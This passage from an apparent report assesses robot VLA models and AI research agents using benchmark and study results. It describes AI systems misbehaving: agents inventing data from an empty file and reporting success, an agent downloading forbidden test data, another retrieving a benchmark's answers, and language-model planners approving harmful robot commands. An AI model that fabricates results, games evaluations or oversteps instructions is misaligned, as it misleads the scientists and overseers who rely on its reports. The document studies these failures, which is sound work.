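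The number of robots at work is no better a measure. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Epoch AI's assessment of what autonomous robots can do leaves out the large majority of deployed industrial robots because they follow scripts or are controlled remotely by a person. The long record of dependable work by those robots doesn't show that a VLA model is reliable.

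### Carrying out the wrong decision

In most of the failures so far, the robot attempted the right thing but did it clumsily. A robot can also fail by competently doing the wrong thing. Suppose a planner chooses the right action 99% of the time and the policy carries out any chosen action successfully 95% of the time. About 6% of tasks then fail, and wrong decisions cause about a sixth of those failures. If the developer improves the policy to 99.9%, the robot also carries out its wrong decisions more dependably. Only 1.1% of tasks then fail, but wrong decisions cause about nine in ten of those failures.

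In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University asked several language models whether a robot should carry out various commands. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Most accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Some judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife.

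The models in this study only answered questions in text, so no robot took a person's cane. A finished product might have a filter that blocks the command or an arm that can't carry it out. The answers are still relevant because a planner has to make the same kind of decision. In SayCan, for example, a robot that could easily lift the cane would get a high success estimate for doing so, and the score has no term for harm to the cane's owner.

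*Safety Not Found (404)* (2026) tests decisions in which nobody intends any harm. In a simulated fire, some language models directed a robot towards danger instead of an emergency exit. The researchers also had models find routes on maps made of text characters, so that they did not have to interpret camera images, and several models failed every time. The map result may not matter much in practice, because ordinary navigation software can find a route without a language model. The choice of destination is more worrying, because a developer might well leave it to the language model, and navigation software will plan a route to a burning room if given that destination. The paper argues that even 99% accuracy is misleading, since the remaining 1% could kill people.

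Both studies tested older models than those on sale in late 2026, so their failure rates should not be applied to current products. There is some reason to expect improvement, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones when serving airline customers. But that test involved no robot, and an agent that has learned not to issue improper refunds may still not understand why a robot shouldn't move a cane away from the bedside.

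Generalist reports that GEN-1 improvises, for example by shaking a bag to settle an object inside or reaching for things that fall. Reaching for a falling object helps when a washer slips out of the gripper, but it could be dangerous if the object is a knife and a worker is reaching for it too. Generalist acknowledges that such unplanned behaviour can be a liability, and that developers must also define what a robot should not do.

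A buyer can test the planner's decisions separately by giving it commands and scenes with the motors switched off. If it approves none of 300 harmful commands, its true approval rate for commands of that kind is probably below 1%. The test must also include harmless commands, because otherwise a planner that refuses everything would pass. Some of the harmless commands should use the same words as the harmful ones. For example, "Take the wheelchair away" is harmless if the wheelchair's user has just got into a car, but harmful if she is sitting on a park bench.

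## How research agents perform outside the benchmark

Mathematics is a good place to start judging research agents because its results are among the quickest to check. Agents have also had some of their most impressive successes there, many on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects these problems on a website that lists each as open or solved.

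In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), because the model had found published solutions that he did not know about. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a real discovery by one of its general-purpose models, which had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, would have recommended the result for the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

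Neither announcement lets an outsider calculate a success rate, which requires knowing how many problems the agent failed to solve as well as how many it solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results.

### Seven hundred open problems

A team led by Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures as well as the successes. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and has a built-in checker, also based on a language model, that rejects answers it judges to be wrong. Mathematicians then graded the answers that passed. Most of these mathematicians were not specialists in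 the topics, so they removed the weaker answers first, and specialists examined the remaining 27.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own checker | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 4 |

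More than two-thirds of the graded answers were fundamentally flawed, although the checker had passed them all. This is an example of the problem of rare discoveries, described in the section on scientific requirements. The mathematicians had to reject 187 answers to find 13 useful ones, and a laboratory without specialists could not have told them apart.

Another 50 answers were correct but useless, because Aletheia had solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend. Sometimes the website or Erdős had stated the problem wrongly. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings, and Aletheia had not been given the site's definition.

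Of the 13 useful answers, nine were not new. In five cases Aletheia found a published solution, and in four it produced a solution that people later found in the literature. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent can reproduce an argument from its training data without crediting anyone. They spent longer searching for earlier solutions than checking the proofs, and the search reduced the number of apparently new results from nine to four. They judge that none of the four would be enough for a research paper on its own.

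Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof for one of the four problems and disagreed about whether it was correct. One rejected it because he thought a step that the others considered standard was not rigorous enough. They could not settle the disagreement, so the team published the proof from another run.

Feng and colleagues also criticise how people argue that AI accelerates science. Those who make this argument usually count the cases in which a model was faster than a person and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers and looking for earlier sources. In this study, people did all of that work and also rewrote the solutions for publication.

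### The same budget for every problem

Many Erdős problems are obscure, and some turned out to be easy once anyone tried them. For a harder test, Bloom chose 68 that he considered difficult and important enough for a paper in a high-level journal. The research group Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The models worked without human guidance or internet access, but had mathematical software and an offline library of papers. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

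OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two successes against none could easily be luck, so the more informative evidence comes from further attempts that Epoch made with Astra, often with larger budgets:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
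| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 |

Astra solved the two problems from the official run every time, so those successes were probably not luck. But it failed all 172 attempts on the 56 unsolved problems, so its average chance of solving one of them is probably below 2% per attempt. A mathematician can't tell in advance which kind of problem she has, but because Lean checks the proof, a failed attempt takes her time and money without leaving her with a false theorem.

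The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems, or more than $44,000 per solved problem.

The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it includes a proof of a deep result that the paper only cites.

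Other results suggest a higher success rate under different conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In that round, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four systems on seven of the ten problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released Astra's results on ten open problems in August 2026, with Lean proofs for all ten. Bloom called these results "big news" and ranked them above the unit-distance disproof, according to SiliconANGLE.

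Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so 17 out of 68 is not a model's success rate, but it does show that the September result was not an upper limit.

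People still supplied the questions. Bloom selected the problems, and he and others made sure the Lean statements matched them. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

### Whole research projects

In most research, scientists have to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle them and when to give up, rather than being given a precise statement to prove. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents can do this, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not made public. One is about the personas that language models adopt, and the other is about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data.

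Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a further budget for graphics processors. It could search the web, rent computers and send its drafts to automated reviewers. The original papers were not online, so it could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

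The graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Neither agent made substantial progress on its research question, though the graders found a few minor results interesting. The agents did complete all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors.

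The agent in the distribution-shift project tried six ways of reading a warning signal from inside a model. When none worked, it concluded that no such signal was useful, although six failed attempts don't rule out other methods. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours, when its first method gave some positive results.

More feedback did not help much. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later considered most serious. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but kept the same data and methods. It is unclear how good the tool was, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both papers.

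*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports similar problems with earlier models. In the pipeline they built, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned machine-learning projects and Claude models wrote the code and the papers. Of four projects, one failed during implementation and two failed when the results came in. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

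The two studies describe overlapping kinds of failure:

| Failure | How it showed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | The agent presented weak negative results as substantial findings | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Uncreative response to criticism | It added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Failure to backtrack | It gave up its most ambitious aim within ten hours and never changed direction again | Kirgis and colleagues |
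| Poor sense of time and money | It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Instruction drift | It exceeded the nine-page limit and cut the required exploration short | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Habits from training data | It installed an old software library after an instruction to find the newest | Trehan and Chopra |
| Implementation drift | When training ran too slowly, it replaced the planned method with a simpler one | Trehan and Chopra |
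| Loss of memory | It made up new settings instead of using those in the plan | Trehan and Chopra |
| Overexcitement | It declared success despite obvious failures | Trehan and Chopra |

Trehan and Chopra also identify too little knowledge of the field and weak taste in designing experiments. Implementation drift is probably the most dangerous for a reader, because the code runs and produces a result that no longer tests the original idea.

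Both studies are small. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, and their graders had co-written the study, had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. The team therefore released the reviews and repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and the same kinds of failure appeared. The results are evidence against handing an AI a whole project of this kind, but they don't give a failure rate for research in general.

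People also helped more than a word like "autonomous" suggests. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable version. Trehan and Chopra chose their four ideas after consulting researchers who had written earlier papers, and ended most of the failed experiments themselves. They also edited the successful paper in two rounds with Claude, the second time to tone down its claims. In their declaration to the conference, they nevertheless rated the writing as at least 95% AI and described the human part as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing.

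Acceptance by a conference is weak evidence of reliability. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those that were accepted, just as a robotics company can publish only its best runs.

### When the honest answer is "I can't do this"

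An agent sometimes can't finish its task honestly, for example because the data file is empty. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 such situations, three for each of 11 traps, where the right response is to admit that the task can't be completed as requested. Seven models attempted all 33 with the same simple set of tools, for a total of 231 runs. People then compared each report and the record of the agent's actions with a checklist written in advance.

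The headline problem rate of 34.2% includes both misconduct and inadequate work. In 36 runs (15.6%), the graders judged that the agent had committed explicit misconduct, such as inventing data and presenting them as real. In about 43 others, there was no misconduct, but the work was incomplete or used a poor method.

Four of the 11 traps account for more than three-quarters of the problems:

| Trap | Misconduct | All problems |
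|---|---|---|
| The agent can't follow a required tool or protocol | 7 of 21 runs | 20 of 21 runs |
| Data are missing | 7 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| A written procedure has gaps | 5 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| A correlation looks like cause and effect | 4 of 21 | 11 of 21 |

In one of the missing-data tasks, a file of sensor readings contained only column headings. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It then gave vibration and temperature figures for four machines that were not in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. A factory that followed the schedule might service the wrong machine or leave a failing one running.

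In another task, a shop set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so high sales led to more advertising, and advertising may also have increased sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted this problem in a code comment, but then used a method that did not solve it and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%.

No model committed misconduct in the tasks that created an incentive to tune a method on the test data or report only favourable measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned the familiar data science rules against these practices better than the general rule to stop when evidence is missing.

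Misconduct rates also differed between models. Claude committed misconduct in one run out of 33, GPT-5.2 in two and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. Each model had only one run per situation, so the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 isn't meaningful, but the difference between either of them and Kimi is too large to plausibly be chance. All seven models are older than the best models of late 2026.

When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions that pressed the agent to complete its task, the rate of undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents generated artificial data just as often, but were much more likely to say so. A laboratory can therefore get more honest reports by changing a few sentences in its instructions, but those reports may still be based on invented data.

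These percentages aren't error rates for ordinary work, because every situation was a trap. If one project in 20 met such an obstacle, a misconduct rate of 15.6% would affect about one project in 130. But a long project can meet several obstacles, and a scientist who reads only the final report may not notice any of them. The traps also don't test references, so the benchmark can't measure how often they are fabricated. Yang and colleagues mention that others have found fabricated references in conference submissions prepared with AI.

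Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their two projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up their more attractive claims when the experiments did not support them. One possible reason is that they could still hand in a complete paper with a negative result, whereas an agent with an empty data file can complete its report only by inventing something.

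### Wrong equations that fit the data

An agent can also be wrong without inventing anything. Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, built an agent that recalls an equation from materials science, writes code for it and fits it to data. One of their tests used Kuhn's equation, which gives the energy gap of a chain-like molecule, roughly the energy needed to excite one of its electrons:

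true equation: ΔE = h² / (8mL²) × (N + 1) + V₀ × (1 − 1/N)

GPT-4's version: ΔE = h² / (8mL²) × N + V₀

Here h is Planck's constant, m is the mass of an electron, L is the length of the chain and N is the number of electrons that can move along it. V₀ is the energy gap of an infinitely long chain, which the software estimates from the data. GPT-4 left out the 1 in the first term and the whole correction in the second.

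Scientists often judge such a fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that the equation accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score. The true equation scored 0.9770 and GPT-4's incorrect version scored 0.9764. The wrong equation fits almost as well because the correction it leaves out, (1 − 1/N), is close to 1 for these molecules, and the software can compensate for most of the omission by changing V₀. The software estimated V₀ at 1.60 electronvolts with the wrong equation and 1.62 with the true one.

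A scientist who saw only how well GPT-4's equation fit the data would have no reason to reject it. But it might mislead her if she applied it to molecules outside the tested range or used its terms to explain the energy gap.

Alfred and Sundararaghavan report identical fit statistics for two different incomplete equations from GPT-4, but a lower R², 0.9712, when GPT-5 used one of those same equations. At least one of these figures is probably a mistake, so the exact difference in R² is uncertain. Still, all the R² values lie between 0.971 and 0.977, which is too close for R² to reliably separate the true equation from the false ones here.

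The agent did well with better-known science. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both recalled and fitted the standard equations for the strength of metals and the growth of fatigue cracks. GPT-5 also extracted the complete Kuhn equation from a paper after its first attempt to read the file had failed, whereas GPT-4 treated an error message as valid content. When the models were asked to invent a new equation for stretched molecules, each model's equation changed from run to run. Alfred and Sundararaghavan cite a benchmark of 239 equation-discovery problems on which the best system found the exact expression only 31.5% of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now old, and newer models may recall more equations correctly, but that would not make R² a better test.

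Eulig's experiments with simulated muons and electrons, described earlier, show that an agent can get the explanation backwards. Five agents, given no hints, had to find a way to tell the particles apart. None found a measure that worked at every tested distance, and three defended theirs with a false explanation.

All three agents sensibly looked at how much light arrives early, but they wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst than muons. They had measured the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event, which at a distance of 10 metres averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The muon's burst is sharper, since 37% of its light arrives within the first nanosecond, compared with only 17% of an electron's.

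The agents went wrong because they tied the time window to the length of the event. Electrons produce more light in total, so a few photons are more likely to arrive very late. These late photons make the event longer, so its first quarter includes most of the ordinary light. At 25 metres there was less light, and the difference between the particles disappeared.

Eulig gave another five agents a procedure for challenging their own conclusions. None of these runs ended with a false explanation of this kind, but four of the agents tested only windows of five nanoseconds or more, which are too wide to show the difference clearly, and then dropped the measure. These agents needed a finer time scale, which they could not have learned from a general instruction to be critical.

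### Agents that beat expert-built methods

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues report more favourable results in *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026). Working without human direction, their agent built a program that sorts variable stars into seven types by how their brightness changes. The program's accuracy, averaged over the types, was 86.2%. A program based on features that experts had designed by hand reached 83.6%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Another research agent, Kosmos, scored 85.1%, too close to 86.2% to say which agent is better. The weakest agent scored 63.4%.

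For a second task, the agent built a program to predict how mutations change a protein's function. It built one version alone and another with guidance from a machine-learning scientist, who could choose, edit or replace its next hypothesis between rounds of work. The scientist steered it towards modelling the effects of mutations directly. The steered version had a typical rank correlation of 0.551 with the laboratory measurements, compared with 0.531 for the version the agent built alone, and was better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. Only one of 106 existing methods did better than the steered version.

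The scientist's advice therefore probably helped, but not by much. Queen and colleagues compared only one steered program with one autonomous program, so some of the difference may come from variation between runs. The agent alone would still have ranked third among the 113 methods compared.

These successes are consistent with the rejection of the conference papers because the tasks were different. In both prediction tasks, the agent could try many programs and keep the one that scored best on data reserved for scoring. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, no score could measure whether the agent's question was worth asking or its evidence was good enough.

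Agents can also cheat on a scored task, intentionally or not. During an early version of the protein project, the autonomous agent downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. When the researchers found out, they went back to an earlier stage, blocked the download and repeated the later rounds. They also had to exclude Kosmos from the protein comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. If people hadn't checked the records, both agents might have received credit for predictions they had partly looked up.

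Experts were more closely involved in three larger case studies. In one, an astronomer set the direction through 16 rounds of work, while the agent did the programming and most of the trial and error. The agent trained 190 versions of a model that identifies relatively nearby galaxies. Given one nearby and one distant galaxy chosen at random, the best version picks out the nearby one 97.1% of the time, compared with 95.1% for an earlier published method.

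Queen and colleagues also tested how well people can find errors in such work. They inserted false statements into a report on one of the agent's projects and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. The four who had only the report and the code found one inserted error in total, an average of 0.25 each. The other four could also question a second agent with access to the complete record of the project, and they found an average of 3.5 each. With four people per group, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The second group also reported 19 problems that did not match any inserted error, some of which may have been false alarms.

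## Why high average scores do not become dependable performance

An agent may make up readings for an empty data file, and a robot arm may carry on as if it held a pen when it does not. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one does little for the other. Researchers have established some of these causes much more firmly than others.

### Why models state falsehoods

Developers first train a language model to predict text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a *base model*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that well-calibrated base models will produce certain kinds of false statement even if everything in the training text is true.

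Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can take this test without further training. If there are E plausible falsehoods, we label a statement "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and "false" otherwise. The theorem is then:

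share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the test it gets wrong − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements labelled valid and the total the training text gives them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

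The factor of 2 comes from how the test weights falsehoods. They make up half of the test and count equally, so each of the E falsehoods has a weight of 1/(2E). The model mislabels a falsehood as valid only if it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/E, which means it generates the falsehood more than twice as often as the test counts it. Valid statements that the model mislabels as false also lead to errors. Suppose they make up 30% of the training text. The model still has to assign about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The valid ones among them can receive at most V/E in total, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

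A birthday is an extreme case of the theorem. Suppose a model has no information about a chemist's birthday and assigns each of 365 dates the same probability. That probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date false and gets half of the test wrong. With δ at 0, its error rate is at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%, the same as for a random guess.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem implies that the base model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound relies on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new.

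The exact bound subtracts correction terms. For birthdays, with δ at 0, these terms lower the 20% figure to about 18% with 100 million training examples and to about 8% with one million. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), cites later experiments that largely confirm the relationship.

A scientist should therefore be most suspicious of details that only one source reports, such as a yield from a single paper's appendix. Invented references are harder to explain this way, because most papers also appear on their authors' web pages and in other reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may invent references because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Whether or not this conjecture is right, the agent's software can catch invented references by looking up every reference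 in a database.

Language models also make errors unrelated to rare facts, such as miscounting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process fragments of words, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. A better model can fix this kind of error, but reasoning cannot supply a person's birthday if it was not in the training data.

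The theorem has important limits:

- It makes errors inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and later training can move a model in that direction.
- It treats a wrong digit and an invented patient as equally bad, and it counts a long report with one falsehood as a single error.
- It leaves out misunderstandings that depend on missing context, such as an answer about mobile phones when the user meant landlines.
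- It concerns statements, so it can't explain why an agent skips a planned experiment or a robot drops a cup.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers try to remove false statements, but they often judge the result with benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer:

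value of guessing = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

value of "I don't know" = 0

Under this rule, guessing beats silence at any confidence above zero. A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer reverses the result:

value of guessing = 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

With a penalty of L points, a guess is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above L / (1 + L):

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed | Value of a guess at 30% | Value of a guess at 80% |
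|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". To see how this affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it replied "I don't know". The table gives the share of right and wrong answers, which we can calculate from the published scores:

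| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wants to lead an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the testers stated the scoring rule in the question, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to everything.

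The arithmetic is certain, and the experiment shows which choice each scoring rule favours. It is less clear how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks, because developers also use other tests and training signals. A laboratory can apply the remedy by stating a penalty for wrong answers in its instructions and using the same penalty in its acceptance tests. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify such a penalty, so a test that states one is less realistic than one without.

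Penalties also work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. This model should answer every question if the penalty is 1 and none if it is 3, so changing the penalty cannot make it withhold only its wrong answers.

### Why a robot's small errors grow

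People who steer a robot through a task seldom let the gripper get into a bad position, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. When a policy trained on these recordings makes a mistake, it may end up in an unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely. The earlier calculation for long tasks assumed independent errors, so it left out this effect.

In 2010, the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad the effect can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and in situations that the human operator would reach, the policy chooses a wrong movement with probability ε. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and every later step is bad too. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on:

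expected bad steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

Ross and Bagnell's published bound is the slightly looser ε × T². With one mistake per thousand steps, the results are:

| Task length | If the policy corrects every mistake at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | 0.06 bad steps | up to 1.8 bad steps |
| 600 steps | 0.6 bad steps | up to 180 bad steps |

A task that is ten times as long can therefore have about a hundred times as many bad steps. The bound assumes that the task has a fixed length, that no step counts as more than one bad step, and that the tester measured ε in the situations the operator would reach. It is an upper limit, and many tasks have fewer bad steps. For example, a funnel-shaped fixture guides a slightly misplaced part back into position. In Yu and Qiu's trials, policies recovered from 3% to 31% of failures, so results for real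 robots probably fall between the two columns.

The remedy is to collect examples of how to recover. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a method for this in 2011, called DAgger. The robot runs its own policy, and a person specifies the right movement for each situation it reaches, including those after a mistake. The developer adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. If a competent operator could repair any single mistake at a cost of at most u bad steps, the limit becomes approximately:

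expected bad steps ≤ u × ε × T

Here ε is the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches. With u at 3 and the same error rate, the limit for a 600-step task falls from 180 bad steps to 1.8. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. But somebody has to supervise the robot while it makes mistakes, and corrections can't help with damage that no operator could repair, such as a broken cup.

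Drift can also come from the way engineers connect the model to the arm. Hochedel and Lalonde attribute their arm's unstable behaviour partly to mismatches in timing, image processing and coordinates. If the recorded demonstrations describe movements relative to the robot's base but the controller interprets them relative to the gripper, "forward" may become "sideways". Hochedel and Lalonde also suspect that pauses in the demonstrations teach a model to stand still. They conclude that connecting the model to the arm correctly matters more than small improvements to the model.

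### Experience that nobody recorded

RT-2 learned from more than 130,000 recordings. A mishap that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear in only about 13 of them, or fewer if the operators saw it coming and avoided it.

Training recordings may also lack the information needed for a delicate task. OpenVLA receives one camera image and an instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT adds a wrist camera and, optionally, the robot's own position readings. Neither model receives force measurements, so neither can learn directly how hard an operator pressed when a nut began to stick. Force sensors would help if the developer also recorded their readings during training.

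Agia developed a method that traces a policy's successes and failures to the recordings that influenced them most. Developers can use it to decide which recordings to remove and what kind to collect more of. They still have to collect new data for situations that appear in no recording.

Scientific papers also leave out a lot of practical experience. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, use the search for solid battery electrolytes as an example. Experienced researchers know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample rather than the material, and which materials several groups have tried and quietly abandoned. A research agent can't find this in the literature if nobody has written it down.

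Some direct evidence shows that records of failure are valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses. The model then chose conditions for making new vanadium selenites more successfully than experienced chemists did. The study tested only one family of compounds, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere. Bisht and colleagues propose collecting such records on a large scale, for example by having AI systems register each hypothesis before they test it. To record practical skills, they suggest videos of laboratory work with comments by experienced researchers.

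Consulting several models is unlikely to fill the gap. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers to propose new hypotheses based on 102 papers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for the materials science papers was 0.64 between hypotheses from different providers and 0.72 between repeated attempts by one model. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models, instead of ten from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

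Bisht and colleagues suspect that part of this similarity comes from training on human preferences, because raters tend to reward familiar answers. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it. The models might also agree because they learned from much the same literature.

### Why the same request can give different results

Even with random sampling turned off, the same request to a language model can produce different answers, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits:

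(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still slightly affects the result. A data centre processes many users' requests together, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the number of requests can affect this order. If two words have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that choice. An agent might then search for "solvent cost" instead of "solvent yield", find different papers and reach a different conclusion.

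Engineers can fix the order of addition, though this usually makes the computation somewhat slower. A fixed order makes a run repeatable, which helps when investigating a failure, but the agent will also repeat its mistakes. A slightly different wording of the request could still change the result.

No one has yet tested whether larger models are less consistent because they can solve a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues did find that the Gemini models and many Claude models take more actions on harder tasks, and that most models' use of time and computing becomes less predictable on those tasks. Using different methods does no harm if they all lead to the right answer. If some don't, or if an auditor has to follow the steps, a laboratory can require the agent to use one specified method.

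### Pressure to finish

Training can reward an agent for claiming success, just as a benchmark can reward a guess. Suppose an agent really completes 70% of its tasks, and an automatic checker accepts half of its false claims. The average rewards are:

reporting honestly = 0.70

always claiming success = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

In this example, training would favour the agent that always claims success. Whether this happens in practice depends on how developers reward their models, which they seldom disclose in full. Imperfect checkers do exist. Kalai and colleagues report that four of the ten benchmarks they examined are graded by language models, which may accept a confident wrong answer.

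Rewards for completion may teach agents to declare success. This is a plausible conjecture, but the evidence here is indirect. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research showing that training on human preferences can make a model's language more overconfident. In SciIntegrity-Bench, undisclosed fabrication fell sharply when the testers removed the pressure to complete the task. That result shows the effect of instructions, so it doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour.

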